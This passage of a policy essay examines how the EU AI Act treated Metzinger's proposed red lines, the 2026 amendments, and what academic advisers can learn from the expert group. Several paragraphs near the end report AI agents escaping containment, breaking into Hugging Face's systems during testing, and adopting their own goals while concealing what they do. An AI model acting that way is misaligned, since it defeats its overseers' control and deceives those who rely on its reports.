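The AI Act addressed covert AI with a duty to disclose. Article 50, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires developers to design systems so that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. For an ordinary customer service chatbot, the effect is close to what Metzinger wanted, because a company may not pass it off as a person.

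The transparency duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for a banned practice.

### Autonomous weapons

Of the four proposed red lines, the one on autonomous weapons fared worst. Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Metzinger had also wanted to rule out research on such weapons, but the Act separately exempts scientific research and most development work before a product reaches the market. The preamble justifies the military exclusion on the grounds that security is a national responsibility and that international law is a better place for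 rules on lethal force.

International law has not filled the gap. The main UN forum on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a few states can block any agreement. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022), most states supported negotiating a legal instrument, but the convention's review conference in December 2021 could not agree on a mandate to work towards any regulation. In 2023 the members asked government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument in time for the next review conference, in 2026, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

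In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including several Nobel laureates, backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They want governments to agree on international prohibitions, with means of enforcing them, by the end of 2026, which is now less than four weeks away.

### Long-term risks

The long-term section of the December 2018 draft proposed no prohibition, but the law now covers part of its subject. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Smuha, who coordinated the expert group, explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that legislators added these rules after such systems, especially ChatGPT, spread rapidly. If a model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", its developer must evaluate it, test it against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

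Academics helped lead the drafting of a code of practice that sets out how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they obey the law. The risks that signatories must assess include loss of human control over a model. In April 2019, many members of the expert group had considered such scenarios unrealistic, according to a footnote in the Guidelines.

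In December 2018, the drafters placed self-improving general AI in the "very distant future". Less than eight years later, leading AI companies use their own models to write code and do part of their research. People still supervise this work, whereas the draft was about systems that improve themselves without supervision. Even so, the members who wanted to keep the subject in the text now look more far-sighted than those who wanted it out. The draft's concern about suffering machines is not reflected in the Act, which defines systemic risk by its effects on people and society.

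### Enforcement and the amendments of 2026

The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that authorities must assess each case separately, and the Commission's guidelines on interpreting the bans are not binding. Much therefore depends on national authorities, and some countries were slow to set up the necessary structures. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, gives this delay as one reason for the changes.

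The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended and postponed the rules. They added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package*. One covers "nudification" apps, which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The other covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks these bans by offering a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks them only by using a system to make such material.

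The nudification ban shows that the EU can draw a red line quickly when it wants to. The ban applied about a year after the Commission proposed the package in November 2025. Nudification is not on the list that Metzinger recalled, which supports the 2018 drafters' choice to leave their list open-ended.

The same amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The delay is 16 months for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and 12 months for AI in regulated products. It also applies to facial recognition searches of recorded footage, which are classed as high-risk. The amendments did not roll back the bans already in force, but they did weaken the duty on staff training. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI knowledge and now need only take measures to support it. The online guide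 *Digital Omnibus on AI* is therefore only partly right that "nothing already in force was rolled back".

### Did ethics delay the law?

The best evidence for Metzinger's charge is that the expert group stopped its talks on regulation in November 2018 to finish the Guidelines. This left less time to discuss law. The Commission wanted the Policy Recommendations by June 2019, according to Klöver and Fanta, and the group still delivered them that month. It is harder to tell whether the pause changed what they said. *An EU Approach to AI*, by the Irish think tank IIEA, notes that the group warned against "prescriptive regulation" for fear of holding back innovation, but the experts might have written the same after a longer discussion.

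The Act's preamble does cite the Guidelines and repeat their seven requirements, and Article 5 bans citizen scoring and some facial recognition. According to Smuha, no new regulation was envisaged in 2018, and the Commission changed course partly because the expert group pointed out gaps in existing law, and partly because of pressure from civil society and some companies' wish for legal certainty. If so, the group helped to bring about the law. Smuha had a professional stake in the group's success, but she does not give it all the credit.

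It also fits awkwardly with Smuha's 2019 defence that the Guidelines were supposed to be one measure alongside many legal ones. If the Commission had no plan for an AI law, critics had some reason to fear that voluntary ethics would take its place. Metzinger could even reply that talk of ethics was why nobody had such a plan.

The pause does not show that the Commission would otherwise have proposed a law sooner. The Guidelines influenced the wording of the law, as the citations show, but they could also have delayed it. Metzinger's case would be much stronger if the Commission had shelved a bill until the ethicists finished, but Smuha's account suggests that no such bill existed.

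The dates put a rough limit on how much delay the ethics debate could have caused. Almost six years passed between the essay and the first bans. The group had spent about nine months on the Guidelines, while the legislators took more than three years to turn the Commission's proposal into law. The best-documented delay came later, when Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk duties. They cited late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, problems unrelated to the ethics debate.

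## What academics who advise governments can learn from the case

Academics held 19 of the expert group's 52 seats, according to Charlotte Stix's *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), so they share responsibility for what the group produced. Together with civil society, they had a nominal majority, yet the red lines were still dropped. They could have foreseen some of the difficulties before joining, because the call for experts announced the nine-month deadline and the plan for voluntary guidelines.

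### Before accepting a seat

An academic invited to join an expert group can ask who the other members will be. Stix (2021), who coordinated the EU group for a time, studied its methods in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* to see what other bodies could copy. This is another insider's view and mostly favourable, but Stix thinks the balance between industry and civil society could have been better, and that the people whom AI is most likely to harm should have an "outsized say". The Commission could pick under-represented organisations itself, such as the European Network Against Racism, instead of waiting for applications. That would fill gaps in the membership, but it would also let the Commission choose its own critics.

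In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, the legal scholar Michael Veale (2020) faults the group's second text for its framing as well as on questions of representation and expertise. He argues that it neglected power and infrastructure, which roughly means who controls the data, computers and platforms that everyone else depends on. A better-balanced group might not have solved this problem. An ethicist who agrees to write principles for individual AI systems will find it hard to raise that subject later, so it is better to argue about the scope of the work before accepting it.

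It also matters who decides the final wording. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann drafted the red lines, but the other members had to accept them. For the code of practice on general-purpose AI, in 2024 and 2025, the Commission instead appointed independent chairs, many of them academics, who wrote the text after hearing from companies, campaigners and researchers. A chair could keep a sentence that a company disliked, although companies still had some leverage because nobody could make them sign.

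The Commission also invited the model developers to separate workshops with the chairs, and civil society groups complained that industry had privileged access. Such meetings were defensible because the developers knew their own systems best and would have to carry out the code, but they also had the strongest reasons to weaken it.

The resulting code is more concrete than the Guidelines in at least one respect, because a developer must state who in the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks its most serious risks. However, having academic chairs did not get rid of vagueness, since the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a whole report on how to interpret these duties. In November 2026, several non-profits and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders to warn that the most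 demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Guidelines' assessment list had the same weakness, but the Commission can now demand information from developers and eventually fine them.

An academic who wins an argument in an advisory group may have to win it again in a standards committee, because technical standards will fill in much of the AI Act's detail. Experts quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* want these standards to be written more openly. One of them, the law professor Karen Yeung, was also a member of the expert group.

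### Money from companies

In April 2019, Metzinger spoke about conflicts of interest to university leaders at the European University Association's conference in Paris, warning that technology companies were funding research on AI ethics to create an illusion of action and so delay regulation. His main example, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), was the Technical University of Munich, which had accepted $7.5 million from Facebook to found a centre for AI ethics. In his view, the university had done "great damage to its reputation".

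Christoph Lütge, the head of the centre, replied that the centre had no obligation to Facebook. He added that ethical judgements should be based on the outcome, whatever the company's motives. This test is reasonable but hard to apply, because nobody can know which questions the centre would have studied with other money.

Metzinger wanted public money instead, with the EU spending an eighth of its AI research budget on the technology's ethical implications. Magnus Rattray, a data scientist at the University of Manchester, agreed that companies should pay taxes and let governments fund such centres. But Rattray was involved with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science, and the audience asked him about its corporate money. He answered that the institute used this money only for the companies' own projects, and that a national institute could hardly avoid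 working with firms that held so much data.

Company funding was already common in the field. The student report *Big Tech Companies' Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (Hassanpour, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate by Abdalla and Abdalla that 58 per cent of AI ethics faculty at four North American universities (MIT, Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley) had received money from large technology companies. The figure does not cover Europe or show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, but it suggests that a government looking for AI ethicists without such ties would have to leave out many of the best-known candidates.

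In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, *Geist aus der Flasche* ("Genie out of the bottle"), Metzinger said that Huawei, Google and other companies were also making friendly offers to individual philosophers, whom they wanted for their ethics washing. Companies were also hiring computer scientists before they had finished their doctorates, and Metzinger thought universities would have to pay at least four times a professor's salary to get them back. He partly blamed academic philosophy, which had perhaps reacted too slowly.

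### The scientific panel and its rules

The EU now has an advisory body on AI without company representatives, the AI Act's scientific panel, which helps the European Commission's AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works. The Commission selects up to 60 experts through an open call, with no more than three from any one European country, for renewable two-year terms. While serving, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interest that others could reasonably see as a conflict, including the interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

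These rules are much stricter than those of 2018, when the expert group openly included company employees. But the rules still do not bar people who worked for a developer before their term or plan to do so afterwards. A gift like Facebook's would probably not disqualify a Munich professor either, because the university received the money, but the professor would presumably have to declare it.

Companies can still advise officials through a separate Advisory Forum, which has 174 members from industry, academia and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). In November 2026 the forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones. This lets officials hear from industry without giving companies a veto over the scientists.

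The panel also has more power than the expert group had. Its members can send the AI Office a formal warning about a model by a simple majority, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. A request for information from a developer needs the support of only a third of the members, although the office may refuse to pass the request on. The expert group worked by consensus, so a minority there could mainly block decisions.

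The panel's record is still short. Applications closed in September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, but the Commission did not announce the members until June 2026. Most of the 60 work in academia. The members include Stix, as well as Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who all helped lead the drafting of the code of practice. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. In the best-known case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

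The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to say how often models had escaped containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. At their first in-person meeting, on 23 November, the panel's members were still working out what to study first.

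A philosopher who wants to argue for new prohibitions would probably find the panel frustrating. The European Commission lists mostly technical fields of expertise, such as model testing, cybersecurity and measuring computing power. The panel helps enforce rules that legislators have already made, and nobody has asked it what else should be prohibited.

### Dissent, allies and threats to leave

As a member of the expert group, Metzinger could have written a dissenting opinion instead of signing the Guidelines, even though he partly admired them. This would have given him a dated, official document in which to set out the proposed red lines word for word and answer the arguments against them.

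The critics could also have tried to force a vote by withholding their consent. If a simple majority was enough, the 29 members from academia and civil society could have outvoted the 23 from industry. But they would have had to stay united, and the academics disagreed about other parts of the text. If they had won narrowly, many of the companies in the group would have voted against the guidelines. Because the guidelines were voluntary, those companies would not have followed them.

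Members also had little time. By Smuha's dates, the whole group met only twice between the Helsinki meeting in October 2018 and the publication of the draft without red lines that December, and the second meeting ended four days before publication. Members who wanted to save the red lines needed agreed wording and committed allies by early November. An academic used to the pace of journals could easily miss such a deadline.

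Academic advisers can also threaten to resign. If two academics did threaten to withdraw over the long-term section, the threat may have helped them get their way. But such a threat works for any member whose departure would embarrass the group, whatever cause they support. It also loses its force once a member has made it and stayed.

Companies can also threaten to leave. In the 2021 interview, Metzinger recalled that they had openly said they would quit Europe if it began to regulate. He also said there was a good argument that strict standards might push innovative research into countries with lax ones. The EU has since regulated, and OpenAI and Anthropic still offer their models there, though some research may have moved. But a developer that moves its laboratory abroad must still obey the AI Act to sell in the EU, so an adviser who hears this threat should ask which activity would leave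 and which rule it would escape.

### Speaking out

Metzinger's essay came too late to change the Guidelines. Criticism from a member would have been more useful during the public consultation on the draft, when the group was asking for help with its list of critical concerns. It might have angered colleagues, but they could still have acted on it.

Metzinger kept his seat after publishing the essay, and Forschung & Lehre describes him as a member until 2020. The benefits of publishing it are harder to trace. The essay gave later critics a much-quoted example, but there is no evidence that it influenced the group's later call for a scoring ban.

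Access Now, which also had a member in the group, criticised the Guidelines more cautiously. Its *Laying down the law on AI* supported their aims but called them only a first step. An organisation can criticise publicly more easily than a professor can, because people expect it to take positions and its member does not have to attack colleagues in person. Metzinger represented an organisation too. By his own account, he spoke for 800 universities and 37 national rectors' conferences, and a public statement from them might have carried more weight than his essay.

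Members of the scientific panel have less freedom to speak because they can see companies' confidential information. They sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission may dismiss those who break it. A member who told journalists which colleague had argued for what, as Metzinger and Pachl did, might be in breach, depending on whether the discussion counted as confidential. The panel's opinions should become public, but Commission staff run the secretariat that publishes them, and the secretariat can withhold trade secrets or anything that concerns the EU's "strategic interests".

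A body that publishes under its own name gives its members less reason to go to the press. The United Nations has a separate panel of 40 independent experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released a brief on the Hugging Face break-in less than three weeks before the EU panel's special meeting. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) states that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The experts did not need the consent of the company named in the brief to publish this blunt finding about its product.

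### Staying, leaving or refusing

The best argument for staying is that advisory texts can turn into law. Stix points out that the Commission based the legal duties it first proposed for high-risk AI on the Guidelines' seven requirements. A member who had left in 2018 would have had no say in those requirements. Stix accepts that a workable compromise may look inadequate to an ethicist, but thinks policy often has to start from one. The AI Act's ban on live facial recognition by the police came out of years of bargaining and, despite its exceptions, still forbids some uses. That is evidence against a reply Metzinger could make, that a red line does not survive bargaining.

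The argument for leaving an advisory group starts with the credibility an academic's name gives to others. In the introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), Ben Green argues that the underlying dispute is over what "ethics" means and who gets to define it. On this view, companies can call themselves ethical without changing much, and a respected philosopher's signature makes the label more convincing. Leaving withdraws that endorsement, but the academic also loses a say in the group's work, so timing matters. AlgorithmWatch had already left when the red lines were dropped, and its departure did not prevent this.

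Academics who refuse to join an expert group may still have influence. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a body of specialists that advises the Commission, had already written a statement on AI, which the expert group used as its first theoretical source. The European Group can also choose its own subjects, as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* explains, and it published new advice on AI in November 2026. An ethicist there does not have to negotiate the wording with companies. However, others decide what to do with the text, and in 2018 they included the companies.

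For someone in Metzinger's position, staying in the expert group was probably right, because he could work on a text that later shaped a law. Signing the text is harder to defend, because the negotiations were over by April 2019 and he gained nothing by signing that he would have lost by refusing. A refusal might have forced a vote, but the Guidelines would almost certainly have passed. His contributions would have stayed in the text, and his objections would have been in the official record on the day it was published.
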